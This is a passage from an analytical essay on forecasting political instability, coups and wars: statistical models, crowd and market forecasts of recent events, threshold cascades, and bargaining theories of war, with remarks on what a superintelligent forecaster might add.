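Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010), in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, report more than 80% accuracy in forecasting instability two years ahead. They did this work for the CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force. "Instability" here means civil war, genocide, state collapse or a sharp move away from democracy, so it includes some coups but not all.

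"A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability" took 117 cases between 1955 and 2003 in which instability began, and matched each with three countries from the same region that had stayed stable around the same year. Its model used data from two years earlier to classify the 468 cases as stable or unstable. With the cut-off set so that the error rate was about the same for both groups, the model correctly classified 80.3% of the unstable cases and 81.8% of the stable ones.

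It used only four facts about each country: its type of regime, its infant mortality, whether at least four of its neighbours had armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminated severely against a minority. Regime type mattered most. The odds of instability were more than 30 times as high in partial democracies with bitterly polarised factions as in full autocracies.

A quarter of the matched cases were unstable, so about 60% of the model's warnings in that sample were right. Far fewer would be right among all countries, because instability is much rarer among them. Goldstone and colleagues tested this by making forecasts for each year from 1995 to 2004 for nearly every country that was stable at the time, and flagging the fifth of countries with the highest risk. The flagged countries included 18 of the 21 that became unstable, but the other 233 warnings were false alarms, so only 7%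 were right.

As with the forecasts of nuclear proliferation, the hit rate is misleading. The model was right 81% of the time, but a forecaster who predicted stability everywhere would have been right 98% of the time. The model was still very good at ruling countries out. Instability occurred in only three of the 995 country-years it didn't flag.

The Brier score gives a better idea of how much uncertainty remained. If the model had given each flagged country a 7.2% chance and every other country 0.3%, it would have scored 0.0158, compared with 0.0166 for the base rate. Those forecasts would have explained less than 5% of the variation in outcomes (an R² below 0.05), even though the model caught six crises out of seven. A superintelligence could do much better, but only if evidence exists that would separate the 18 real crises the model flagged from its 233 false alarms.

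Goldstone and colleagues had expected to need a complex model, but more elaborate analysis of the same kind of data, with neural networks and dozens of other variables, brought no substantial gain over their four-variable model. Their test may slightly overstate the model's accuracy. They re-estimated its coefficients each year from earlier data, but they had chosen the four variables using data that covered most of the test period.

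In *The Future is a Moving Target* (2019), Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues found that the model's performance varied a lot over time. It peaked in 1995–2004, the decade of the original test, and was relatively poor in more recent years. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies that the model had rated as fairly safe, explain only part of the decline. Models of nonviolent uprisings and of armed conflict showed similar problems.

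Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time. This is a problem for any forecaster that learns from the past, including an AI. Only two or three new crises occur each year, so a forecaster could take a decade to notice that an old pattern no longer holds.

### Knowing who is at risk, but not when

Goldstone and colleagues' model was only slightly more accurate with data from one year before a crisis than with data from two years before, and it was still about 75% accurate with data from four years before. If it had been detecting signs that a crisis was about to start, its accuracy should have fallen much faster with older data. It was mostly identifying fragile countries, which stay fragile for years.

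Almost half of the countries that entered its highest-risk tenth became unstable within five years. If the risk was constant, it was about 13% a year, or 1.1% a month. So even in the most fragile countries, a forecaster who predicts no onset of instability next month will nearly always be right. To predict the month when instability will begin, a forecaster needs evidence that changes from month to month.

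Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014), in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, tried to use such evidence. An irregular leadership change breaks the country's rules, whether through a coup, an uprising, a rebellion or an assassination. They counted 45 between March 2001 and March 2014. About 35% were classic military coups, and mass protests caused another 38%.

Their method uses one equation to estimate whether a country is at risk and another to estimate how soon the leader of an at-risk country will fall. The first uses facts that change slowly, such as wealth and type of regime. The second uses facts that change faster, such as monthly counts of protests and threats in news reports. They built seven models of this kind on different themes and combined the forecasts, giving the most weight to a model of unrest spreading from neighbouring countries.

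In the test data, a month with an irregular change had an 84% chance of getting a higher risk estimate than a month without one, but only eight of the 3,772 months had such a change. With the cut-off that Beger and colleagues chose, the model caught about a quarter of the changes. About half of its warnings came within six months of a change, and they were much more reliable than the earlier model's warnings.

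For April to September 2014, the model by Beger and colleagues gave Ukraine a 28% chance of an irregular change of leader, Bosnia and Herzegovina 19%, Yemen 10%, Egypt 7% and Thailand 6%. The Thai army seized power on 22 May, according to Predictive Heuristics, a blog by the modellers. Ranking Thailand fifth in the world was a real success, but few people would act on a forecast of 6%. Thailand was also in open crisis by the time Beger and colleagues delivered their report. A court had ordered the removal of its prime minister the day before.

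The same group did worse on Yemen, as they explain in Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015). They had ranked Yemen third for mid-2014 but only 33rd for January to June 2015, when they gave no country more than a 6% chance. Yemen's president, Abd-Rabbu Mansour Hadi, resigned that January and fled to Saudi Arabia in March.

When the modellers looked for the reason, they found that Yemen ranked high only if they left out data from the 1990s, went back to the previous year's models and kept some suspicious figures on how much of Yemen's population was shut out of power. Those figures ended in 2010, and a statistical procedure had filled in the later years with an increase that nobody had observed. The forecast that looked better in hindsight had therefore depended partly on an error. After mass protests in August 2014, the model did raise Yemen to ninth for September,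 when Houthi rebels took the capital, but Yemen then fell back down the ranking.

Fresher data might have helped. From 2015 the group issued new forecasts every month, and *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes* (Ward and Beger, 2017) reports delays of five days to two weeks. An AI forecaster could update within minutes, which would matter most when a crisis moves quickly in public.

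Later forecasts of coups also gave low probabilities. The highest estimate in Beger and Ward's *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017* was a 12% chance of an attempt in Burundi. CoupCast used machine learning to estimate the risk of coups. It began at the foundation One Earth Future and has since moved between two universities. Its archived estimates stop in August 2021, but its current director planned to relaunch it in 2025.

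People may not do much better than these models. According to slides from Parus Analytics, a political forecasting firm, superforecasters are about as accurate as the task force's models, though this is a loose comparison based on different questions. If they really are equally accurate, both may be near the limit of what can be predicted, or both may lack the same information about what people in fragile countries privately think.

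### Why uprisings surprise people

The economist Timur Kuran tried to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone, including the people who took part. *Now Out of Never* (1991) cites a survey in which 5% of East Germans said they had expected the revolution and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise.

Kuran argues that people living under a repressive government hide what they think. Someone who hates the government may still applaud at its rallies, because she could lose her job or her freedom if she opposed it openly. Protesting becomes less dangerous as more people do it, so each person has a threshold, the number of protesters she needs to see before she will join them. Her threshold depends on how much she dislikes and fears the government, and her neighbours don't know what it is.

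Suppose ten people have these thresholds:

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

The first person protests whatever anyone else does. The next two will each join only if they see two people protesting. They see only one, so they stay at home, and so does everyone else.

Now suppose the police insult the second person's brother, and her threshold falls from 2 to 1. She joins the first protester. The third person now sees two protesters and joins, which makes three, enough for the fourth to join. This continues until all ten are in the street. The change in one person's threshold has increased the number of protesters from one to ten, while lowering the average threshold only from 4.6 to 4.5.

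A poll of how many people dislike the government could usefully show that discontent is widespread. But it would hardly distinguish a country where nobody protests from one on the edge of revolution, because people can be equally unhappy in both. The forecaster needs to know people's thresholds, meaning how many others would have to protest before each person joined.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter found in 1978 that a large crowd can be just as sensitive. In his example, each person joins a protest once a certain share of the crowd has joined. These thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25%. If the standard deviation is 12.2 percentage points, the protest stops growing at about 6% of the crowd. If it is 12.3, almost everyone joins.

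A pollster would need honest answers from about 30,000 people to tell those two crowds apart. A superintelligence might collect that much evidence, as might a government with access to private messages. But people may not know their own thresholds until they see a crowd outside, and a single shooting could change thousands of thresholds overnight. It also matters who can see whom, because three protesters in a village won't affect the capital if nobody there hears of them.

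In Kuran's argument, as in the network model of people changing sides, the uncertainty comes from missing information rather than chance, so a superintelligence might be able to reduce it more than it could reduce uncertainty from chance. How much more depends on whether people leave evidence of what they would do, as well as of what they think.

The fall of Bashar al-Assad in Syria looks like one of these cascades, though among soldiers instead of protesters. He had survived 13 years of civil war, then lost power in December 2024 less than two weeks after a rebel offensive began. A soldier has more reason to desert when he sees his comrades leaving. A forecaster who knew how many tanks Assad had would still have needed to know how many of his soldiers would desert once others did.

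A cascade is much easier to forecast once it has begun, as is the spread of a post on Twitter. Beger and colleagues' estimate of the risk in Ukraine rose tenfold between November 2013, when mass protests broke out, and February 2014, when the president fled.

### Plots among a few people

A coup needs far fewer people than an uprising, but its participants face a similar problem. An officer will be reluctant to act unless he believes others will join him, and he can't see how many will, as a protester can by looking at the crowd. If he asks the wrong colleague, he may be arrested. Plotters therefore tell as few people as possible, and they may leave some commanders to decide on the night of the coup.

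The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Of the attempts that went ahead, 54% succeeded, so a forecaster who knew only that a coup had begun would do little better than chance at predicting whether it would succeed. If conspiracies are included, the success rate falls to 41%, and the true rate is probably lower because some conspiracies never come to light.

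Suppose the plotters in country X need three commanders to join them, and each has an 80% chance of doing so. If the commanders decide independently, the coup has a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of succeeding. Reading the plotters' messages wouldn't improve that forecast if the commanders hadn't yet heard of the plot, because they wouldn't have decided whether to join. A superintelligence that knew the commanders well enough to predict their decisions in advance might give each a 95% chance of joining, which would raise the forecast to 86%.

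The reported attempt in Niger in August 2026 shows how much depends on these choices. According to PRS Group's *Niger Coup Attempt & ICRG Risk Metrics* (2026), mutinous soldiers attacked the presidential palace, the state broadcaster and an air base, but loyal members of the Presidential Guard regained control, reportedly with Russian help. The guard's commander had led the July 2023 coup that brought the junta to power. PRS Group sells ratings of political risk, so it has an interest in stressing the danger.

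Past coups help somewhat in forecasting new ones. *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, an LSE student study, found that a coup in the previous five years was associated with an increase of about 10 percentage points in predicted risk. One likely reason is that officers who have seen a coup succeed more readily believe that others will join the next one.

Sometimes outsiders can't tell even afterwards whether there was a coup plot. When Mali's junta announced that it had foiled one, observers doubted it because the accusations were vague and nobody had seen troops moving. IGCC's *Reflecting on Coup Risk in Mali* notes that CoupCast had estimated a significant risk of a coup in Mali that month. It's unclear whether that was a good forecast of a real plot or a false alarm that coincided with a politically useful claim by the junta.

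### Forecasts made before recent coups

Several crowds recorded probabilities before the coups of 2025. The table lists them with the earlier forecasts by the statistical models:

| Event | Forecast beforehand | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular change in Thailand, April–September 2014 | 6%, ranked 5th | Coup in May |
| Irregular change in Yemen, January–June 2015 | At most 3%, ranked 33rd | President resigned in January |
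| Coup in Africa or Latin America, February–April 2025 | 25% | None |
| Coup in Africa within six months, as of October 2025 | 28% | Coup in Madagascar |
| Coup in Africa or Latin America, mid-November to December 2025 | 30% | Coup in Guinea-Bissau, but question annulled |
| Guinea-Bissau holds presidential and legislative elections in 2025 | 79% | Both held in November |

The Madagascar forecast comes from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa* (2025), a question on a public forecasting site that has since closed. Sixty-nine people took part. In two other scoring periods for the same question, the crowd's final forecasts were 49% and 43%.

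One participant on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site calculated that Africa averaged 1.65 successful coups a year from 1960 to 2023. At that rate, if coups happen independently, the chance of at least one in six months is 56%, twice the crowd's final forecast. The crowd may have had good reason to go lower, since coups were more common in some of those decades than in others, or it may have given too much weight to the two quiet years since Gabon's coup in 2023.

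Either way, forecasters only had to estimate the chance of a coup somewhere in Africa, not in Madagascar specifically. Spread evenly over 54 African countries, a 28% chance of at least one coup is only about 0.6% for each. To give Madagascar a 30% chance, a forecaster would have needed evidence that raised its odds about 70-fold. The crowd's forecast gives no reason to think anyone had such evidence before the crisis became public.

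The two forecasts for Africa and Latin America come from Metaculus. In an early 2025 question, the crowd gave a coup a 25% chance, and none happened. In Metaculus' *Will there be a successful coup in Africa or Latin America* (2025), 97 forecasters, possibly including some bots, gave a 30% chance on 17–18 November. Metaculus then annulled the question about a week before soldiers took power in Guinea-Bissau, so it never scored the forecast.

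In Good Judgment Open's *Will presidential and/or national legislative elections be held in Guinea-Bissau in 2025*, the crowd correctly expected both elections to be held, but its forecast gave little warning of the coup that followed. The elections took place on 23 November, and the coup came three days later. International IDEA (2025) reports that most of the tally sheets were destroyed in the coup, so the electoral commission couldn't publish final results.

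It is unclear whether the president, Umaro Sissoco Embaló, was a victim of the takeover, because opposition politicians and others in the region alleged that he had staged it to stop the election. The RAND question would have counted a president's illegal attempt to stay in power as a coup, but Powell and Thyne's definition requires an attempt to unseat him. A forecaster who understood the situation perfectly could still lose points because of how the question defines a coup.

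After the takeover, Baker Institute's *Guinea-Bissau coup* said the news would come as "no great surprise" to anyone following the region. That may be so, but a week earlier a crowd forecast had put the chance of a coup anywhere in Africa or Latin America by the end of the year at only 30%. Kuran's theory predicts this kind of hindsight, because once a government has fallen, its opponents speak freely and the evidence of its weakness seems to have been there all along.

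These cases are too few to show whether people or models forecast better, and contests between people and AI forecasters add little evidence. At the average rate since 1945, about two successful coups would happen worldwide during a four-month contest, and most contests ask about only a few countries. Past coups can't fill the gap, because their outcomes are in the language models' training data. To find out whether AI forecasts coups better than a good statistical model, researchers would need to publish probabilities from both for every country each month, then wait for enough coups to compare them.

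## Forecasting wars and their outcomes

Researchers already publish regular forecasts for wars, but not for coups. The best-known source is VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) runs with Uppsala University. VIEWS forecasts monthly deaths from fighting that involves at least one government, both for every country and for squares of land about 55 km wide in Africa and the Middle East. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) lists the British, German and Canadian governments among VIEWS's users, but they rarely tell PRIO how they use the forecasts.

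Whether a war will start, how many people it will kill and who will win are separate questions, and forecasters have done much better at some than at others.

### Competitions against simple rules

The first of VIEWS's two competitions asked researchers to forecast changes in the number of conflict deaths in Africa from October 2020 to March 2021. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that most entries scored worse on common measures than a rule that always predicted no change. This result depended partly on the scoring, and the judges set aside one measure because it favoured forecasts of no change.

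The second competition drew 24 entries from 13 teams. The teams had data up to April 2024 and forecast deaths for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. They also made practice forecasts for 2018 to 2023, using only data from before each year began. The organisers asked for a probability for every possible death toll, not a single number.

The main score was the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to quantities. For every possible number of deaths, it takes the forecast probability that the toll will be no higher than that number. It then subtracts 1 if the toll was in fact no higher and 0 if it was higher, squares the difference, and adds up the results. Lower scores are better. The score for a single-number forecast is its distance from the actual toll. If the toll is either 0 or 100, a forecast of 50 deaths therefore scores 50, while a forecast that gives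 each of those tolls a 50% chance scores 25.

Hegre and colleagues tested several simple rules on the practice years. One forecast no deaths anywhere, and another repeated the latest monthly toll, which came from the previous October. A third, called "Conflictology", treated a country's last 12 monthly tolls as 12 equally likely outcomes. The fourth drew on 20 years of records from the whole world and gave every country the same probabilities. Their average scores per country and month were:

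| Year | No deaths | Latest month repeated | Conflictology | Same probabilities everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24.1 | 20.2 | 14.5 | 23.6 |
| 2019 | 23.0 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 22.5 |
| 2020 | 32.0 | 23.7 | 21.3 | 31.4 |
| 2021 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 76.9 | 86.6 |
| 2022 | 121.0 | 131.0 | 124.0 | 120.3 |
| 2023 | 53.5 | 679.0 | 50.4 | 52.7 |
| All six years | 56.8 | 158.2 | 49.4 | 56.2 |

A forecast of zero misses by the actual number of deaths, so the "no deaths" column also shows the average number of deaths per country each month. In 2019, when most of the previous year's wars continued, Conflictology's error was 60% lower than this. In 2022, its error was slightly higher than that of forecasting peace everywhere. The best of the four rules that year gave Ukraine the same chance of war as Iceland, so it had no resolution.

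Forecasters can miss the end of a war as badly as the start of one. Repeating the latest month's death toll gave poor forecasts in 2021–2023, which Hegre and colleagues attribute to new wars. But new wars can't explain the score of 679 in 2023. Deaths averaged only 54 per country each month that year, so forecasts that were too low could have missed by at most 54 on average. The rule must have predicted far too many deaths, probably because it repeated the October 2022 toll from Ethiopia, where a truce in November ended the war in Tigray.

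The real forecasts for 2024–25 had similar results. PRIO reports that as of February 2025, Conflictology ranked above every entrant, both for whole countries and for the smaller squares. The entrants included neural networks of the kind that underlies language models, and a system that tracked topics in more than six million newspaper articles. The ranking was provisional because several months remained. A few entries were nearly as simple as Conflictology, and one team had used the same idea before the organisers added it as a benchmark.

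This resembles the football study, in which a formula based on past wins was almost as accurate as the betting market. But it is weak evidence of a limit on what anyone could forecast. The entrants mostly used past death tolls and slow-moving national statistics, and their newest data were more than two months old when the forecast period began. Someone who followed the news every day would have known much more.

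None of the entries was an AI forecaster of the kind that competes on Metaculus. Such a system could enter by giving probabilities for each country's monthly death toll. Beating Conflictology over several years would be better evidence of skill at forecasting wars than a high place in a general contest. With technical help from VIEWS, Canada's defence department has since launched a similar competition that also asks for machine-generated explanations of the forecasts.

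### Why new wars are harder to forecast

A country at war this month will probably be at war next month, because the armies, the weapons and the reasons for fighting are still there. Last month's death toll therefore helps a lot in predicting next month's. In a peaceful country the toll is zero, as it was in 87% of the country-months that Hegre and colleagues studied. If a country has had no deaths for 12 months, Conflictology's forecast is zero deaths for the next year, with no chance of any, so all of the rule's success comes from places that are already violent.

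More elaborate models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Hegre and colleagues say that even very sophisticated models often fail to predict outbreaks in previously peaceful places. New wars, like coups, are also rare, so most warnings of them would be false alarms.

In *Predicting Armed Conflict* (2017), the political scientists Lars-Erik Cederman and Nils Weidmann warned against hoping that huge quantities of data would produce good forecasts of political violence without any theory of its causes. In *Conflict Forecasting and Its Limits* (2017), Thomas Chadefaux asked whether forecasts failed because of poor models and data, which researchers could gradually improve, or because something about conflict will always be unpredictable.

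Chadefaux's group later entered the VIEWS competition with a model called ShapeFinder. It searches the past for death tolls that rose and fell in a similar way to recent ones, then averages what happened next. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares it with VIEWS's own forecast for the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 map squares and ShapeFinder in eight, while the true number of such squares was seven. The VIEWS forecast looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's map. This is a single example from an already violent area, chosen to illustrate ShapeFinder's advantages. It shows that better models can still improve forecasts of continuing wars, but it doesn't answer Chadefaux's question about new ones.

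In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Joel Brenner (2026), a former head of US counterintelligence policy, doubts that AI will solve the problem. He recalls that the United States stopped flying spy planes over Cuba for 38 days in 1962. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not put offensive missiles there, reasoning that it had never done anything like that before. Brenner thinks a system trained only on the past would tend to make the same mistake.

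That is a good criticism of Conflictology, which can't predict a toll that a country hasn't had in the past year. It is less convincing against a system that can also read about this week's troop movements and infer their purpose. Such a system would still have to deal with leaders who conceal their plans while they bargain. But most statistical models of war haven't used even public evidence of this kind, so forecasts of new wars could probably be improved somewhat without access to secrets.

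### A few wars cause most of the deaths

Most wars are fairly small, but a few kill hundreds or thousands of times as many people as a typical one. The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson noticed this pattern, called a heavy-tailed distribution, in the 1940s.

A simple process can produce it. Suppose every war kills at least 1,000 people and has a 30% chance of ending before each doubling of its death toll. Of 1,000 such wars, this many would pass each level:

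| Deaths | Wars that reach this level |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4,000 | 490 |
| 32,000 | 168 |
| About 1 million | 28 |
| About 33 million | 5 |

With each doubling of the death toll, the number of wars that reach it falls by 30%, but those wars are twice as deadly. Wars that kill 2,000 to 4,000 people therefore kill about 1.4 times as many in total as wars that kill 1,000 to 2,000, and the same ratio holds at every later doubling. The typical war kills fewer than 4,000 people, so the average death toll depends almost entirely on the few largest wars.

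This makes past averages a poor guide. Someone who studied 50 of these wars would have about a one in four chance of seeing none that killed a million people, and in that case they would badly underestimate the average death toll. Real wars don't grow this regularly, but historians have the same problem, because a single world war changes the average for a whole century.

In this example, a war that has already killed a million people is exactly as likely to double in size as one that has killed 1,000. To forecast how large a particular war will become, a forecaster needs to know what will stop it, such as exhaustion, a ceasefire or one side's defeat. A superintelligence that could foresee this would greatly improve on forecasts based on the historical record, but studying the record more carefully wouldn't help much.

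Conflict deaths are spread unevenly across countries. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) counts those between August 2024 and July 2025. Seventy-seven countries had at least one. Ukraine had the most, with 57,166, and Israel and Palestine together came second, with 17,427. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had 14,537 and Sudan had 10,506.

This is a reason for forecasters to give more than an expected death toll. Suppose one country is certain to have ten deaths next month, while another has a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths and will otherwise have none. Both have an expected toll of ten, but only the second needs plans for a catastrophe. Partly for this reason, Hegre and colleagues asked for probabilities across the full range of possible death tolls.

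The competitions are also less reliable because the few large wars in a year mostly decide who wins. A year contains thousands of country-months, but the score is based on deaths, so a model that is right about Ukraine can beat one that is better almost everywhere else. Luck may therefore matter as much in these rankings as it does in the Metaculus Cup.

### Who wins

Political scientists usually measure a country's strength by averaging its shares of the world's soldiers, military spending, iron and steel production, energy use, population and city-dwellers. For a dispute between two countries, the "capability ratio" is one side's average divided by the sum of both averages. If one country has 6% of the world's capabilities and its opponent has 2%, the first country's ratio is 0.75.

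Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the capability ratio, which compares the strength of the two sides, was "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how military disputes end. They applied machine learning to the same data and produced a measure that was about ten times better. Replacing the ratio with this measure in 18 other studies usually improved the results, even on data the models hadn't been fitted to.

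Carroll and Kenkel's new measure is about ten times better than the capability ratio, but the gain may still be modest because the ratio barely improves forecasts. For example, if the ratio removed 1% of the error in forecasts, the new measure would remove about 10%. Still, Carroll and Kenkel improved the forecasts without any new information, which supports the view that some of what looks like chance in politics is poor use of evidence. However, most of the disputes are threats, shows of force or brief clashes, so the finding may not apply to long wars.

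Counts of soldiers and steel leave out morale, skill and help from other countries. The war in Afghanistan shows how much these can matter. On 8 July 2021, President Joe Biden said it was "highly unlikely" that the Taliban would overrun the whole country. He compared the government's 300,000 well-equipped troops with about 75,000 Taliban. US intelligence was more pessimistic. On 11 August a defence official told Reuters that the Taliban could take Kabul within 90 days, and they took it on 15 August.

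In early February 2022, Mark Milley, the most senior US general, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full Russian invasion. US agencies correctly predicted the invasion, but Kyiv didn't fall. Russian troops withdrew from the area around the city within six weeks, and the war was still killing tens of thousands of people a year in 2025.

Neither "highly unlikely" nor "could" is a probability, so we can't score these statements, but both overrated the side with more soldiers and equipment.

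The Afghan army had lost much of its American air support and many of the contractors who kept its own aircraft flying. Many units surrendered with little fighting, and each surrender gave the next unit less reason to hold out. Ukraine's army and public resisted harder than many outsiders had expected, and they had Western weapons and intelligence. Western governments sent far more help once it was clear Kyiv would hold, so Ukraine's early success made later success more likely.

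A better forecaster could have found some of this evidence in advance, such as the departure of the contractors, which was public knowledge. But whether a soldier fights, like whether one of Kuran's protesters marches, depends partly on what he thinks others will do. A superintelligence might have given Kyiv much better odds than Milley seemed to, though near certainty would have been harder to justify before the first few days of fighting.

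### The 2026 war with Iran

Forecasters recorded many more probabilities for the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran at the end of February 2026. Their forecasts of its start were good. A week before the war, the crowd in Good Judgment Open's *Will the US' national military forces attempt to execute a military strike* (2026) gave a 75% chance of a US strike by 26 December, up from about 62% a month earlier. Mammoth Times' *The Price of Conflict* (2026) reports that Polymarket's price for a strike by 30 June rose from 48% in the first week of January to 83% by mid-January.

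These numbers are far higher than any that crowds gave for the coups of 2025. Iran was an easier case, because the United States had already bombed at least three of its nuclear sites in June 2025 and the preparations for an attack were visible. In Metaculus' *Will the United States attack Iran before April 2026?*, the reasons for expecting an attack included an American military build-up and the weakness of Iran's government. Conflictology could have used the deaths from 2025, but not the build-up.

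The crowd was more confident that a strike would happen than about its timing. If the 75% had been spread evenly over the remaining ten months, the week the war began would have had only about a 1.7% chance. Forecasters surely thought the risk was higher than that during the build-up, but a government that wanted to evacuate its citizens would have needed a much more precise date.

Forecasting a strike is also different from forecasting a war. A single bomb on Iranian territory would have resolved the Good Judgment Open question as yes, so the crowd's 75% covered both a one-night raid and a war lasting months. That difference is large because a few wars cause most of the deaths.

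Once the war had started, forecasters expected it to be fairly short. *State of the Iran Conflict* (2026), an anonymous summary of Polymarket prices on 10 March, reported a 76% chance that it would end by 30 June and said traders expected a ceasefire in April or May. The US and Iran agreed to one before May, according to Metaculus' *Will the US and Iran agree to a ceasefire before May 2026?*. Some commenters there had been much more pessimistic, and one put the chance of a ceasefire at the time near zero.

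The ceasefire didn't settle whether the war was over. In early May, ScrollNews' *When Will the US-Iran War End?* (2026) described a new escalation and fragile mediation, and reported a 28% market probability of a permanent peace deal by the end of June. Someone who had forecast the end of the war in March could have been right or wrong, depending on whether a ceasefire counted as the end.

Forecasts of the regime's survival were less certain. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died in the first week of the war. Economist Writing Every Day's *Iran on Markets, Markets on Iran* notes that a month earlier, market prices had implied a better than even chance that he would be out of office by the end of the year. Those prices covered any departure from office, including a natural death at 86, so they weren't a forecast of his death in a war.

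Soon after his death, traders gave the regime a 13% chance of falling by the end of March and a 51% chance by the end of the year. These prices implied that if the regime survived March, which it did, it had a (0.51 − 0.13)/0.87, or 44%, chance of falling in the next nine months, about 6% a month. By 8 May, the price for the regime falling by the end of May was 2.2% (Miller 2026, *Analyzing the Iranian Political Market*), or about 3% a month, so traders had roughly halved their estimate of the monthly risk.

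This doesn't make the earlier prices bad forecasts, since a regime with a 13% chance of falling in March would usually survive the month. But all these questions concern one war, so getting several right is much weaker evidence of skill than getting the same number right about unrelated events. The traders did at least allow for the regime's survival, whereas President Trump, according to Brenner, had been certain that Iran's government would collapse before it could close the Strait of Hormuz.

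## Secrets, strategy and forecasts that change the outcome

Even the winner of a war loses lives and money, so two governments that agreed on how a war would end should usually prefer to accept the same terms without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that they sometimes fight anyway mainly because each government knows things about itself that the other can't see and has reasons to lie about them. Outside forecasters usually can't see those things either.

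### Why a war that both sides could foresee would rarely happen

*War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) explains the argument with an example based on Fearon's. States A and B are quarrelling over $100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs each side $20. War is therefore worth $30 to each side (0.5 × $100 − $20). Any split that gives both sides more than $30 is better than fighting.

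When one side is stronger, the range of acceptable splits shifts but doesn't disappear. If A has an 80% chance of winning, war is worth $60 to A and nothing to B, so both prefer any deal that gives A between $60 and $100.

Now suppose the chances are even again, but A doesn't know how much fighting would cost B. B will claim that war would cost it very little, whether or not this is true, because a state that doesn't fear war can demand more. So A has to guess how much to offer. If it offers too much, it wastes money, and if it offers too little, B may fight.

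Say B's cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $50. If A offers B $(50 − y), B fights whenever its cost is below y, which has a probability of y/50. A's expected gain is (50 + y)(1 − y/50) + 30(y/50), which is highest when y is 15. A should therefore offer $35 and accept a 30% chance of war. The risk is smaller if A knows more about B:

| B's cost lies between $0 and | A's best offer to B | Chance of war |
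|---|---|---|
| $20 | $50 | 0% |
| $30 | $45 | 17% |
| $40 | $40 | 25% |
| $50 | $35 | 30% |

Gartzke had concluded from his version of the example that war and peace were equally likely. *Testing War in the Error Term* (Coletta and Gartzke, 2003) reports a mistake in his proof, but his broader argument doesn't depend on the 50% figure. A's offer already reflects everything A knows about B, so the difference between a crisis that ends in war and one that ends in a deal lies in something that at least one side couldn't see. Gartzke expects researchers to become good at anticipating crises, but to do little better than chance at predicting which crises will become wars.

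In the last row of the table, a forecaster who knows only what A knows has an irreducible error of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, however intelligent she is. Someone who has also seen B's accounts can predict the outcome every time. Gartzke accepts that access to states' private information might make wars predictable.

Better reasoning could also help, because Gartzke assumes that governments already make the best use of what they know. If a government is overconfident in a way that outsiders can recognise, a superintelligence might foresee a war from public evidence that the government has misread. His argument therefore applies only to forecasters who know no more than the two governments and reason no better.

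### Wars that could happen without secrets

Some wars could break out even if both sides knew everything. Suppose A has an 80% chance of winning today, but B is rearming, and in five years A's chance will be 30%. Fighting now is worth $60 to A. B can promise A $60 forever, but in five years a war will be worth only $10 to A, so B will be able to demand most of the money back. Since nothing can make B keep its promise, A may attack now. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

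Gartzke thinks such wars are rare. He argues that both sides could have agreed before the fighting to any settlement that could end it, so a war that no settlement could prevent must continue until one side can't fight any more. Governments should foresee how terrible that would be and avoid it. B could also pay A in advance with something hard to take back, such as infrastructure.

But Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. If Taylor was right, commitment problems may be common in the wars that kill the most people. Wars with this cause may also be easier to forecast, because outsiders can often see a rival rearming. A forecaster would still have to judge when fear would lead the weaker side to attack.

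Fearon considers a further exception, a prize that the two sides can't divide, such as a holy city. He thinks it matters little in practice, because one side can take the prize and compensate the other. Gartzke adds that a leader who enjoys risk might prefer a war to any deal, though that would make it hard to explain why he would ever stop fighting.

### The warning before Russia invaded Ukraine

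Before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, anyone could buy satellite pictures of the Russian troops near the border. The pictures didn't show whether President Vladimir Putin meant to invade. The Washington Post reported in early December 2021 that US intelligence had found plans for an offensive involving up to 175,000 troops. On 18 February, President Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade, and the invasion began six days later.

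Crowds on public forecasting sites took the threat seriously, but for most of that winter they were much less sure of an invasion than the US government became. Many European officials doubted that Putin would attack. The French intelligence services reasoned sensibly but reached the wrong conclusion. General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, later told Le Monde that they had thought Russia would lose too much by conquering Ukraine and that Putin had other options.

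France had secret intelligence too, so classified access alone wasn't enough to predict the invasion. The Americans apparently had better evidence of what Putin intended. Even so, US officials had reportedly told allies that the attack might come on 16 February, eight days before it did. Evidence of Russia's plans also couldn't show how hard Ukrainians would fight.

The warning is a strong example of what secret information can add, but it is only one event. Biden also gave no probability, so we can't score his forecast against a crowd's.

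### Analysts with classified access against the Good Judgment Project

The best-known attempt to measure the value of secrets over many questions is an unpublished 2015 study by Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, and colleagues. They compared the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market inside the US intelligence community, where analysts with access to classified information could trade. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, report that the project's best methods beat the market by 34.7% over 139 questions between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014.

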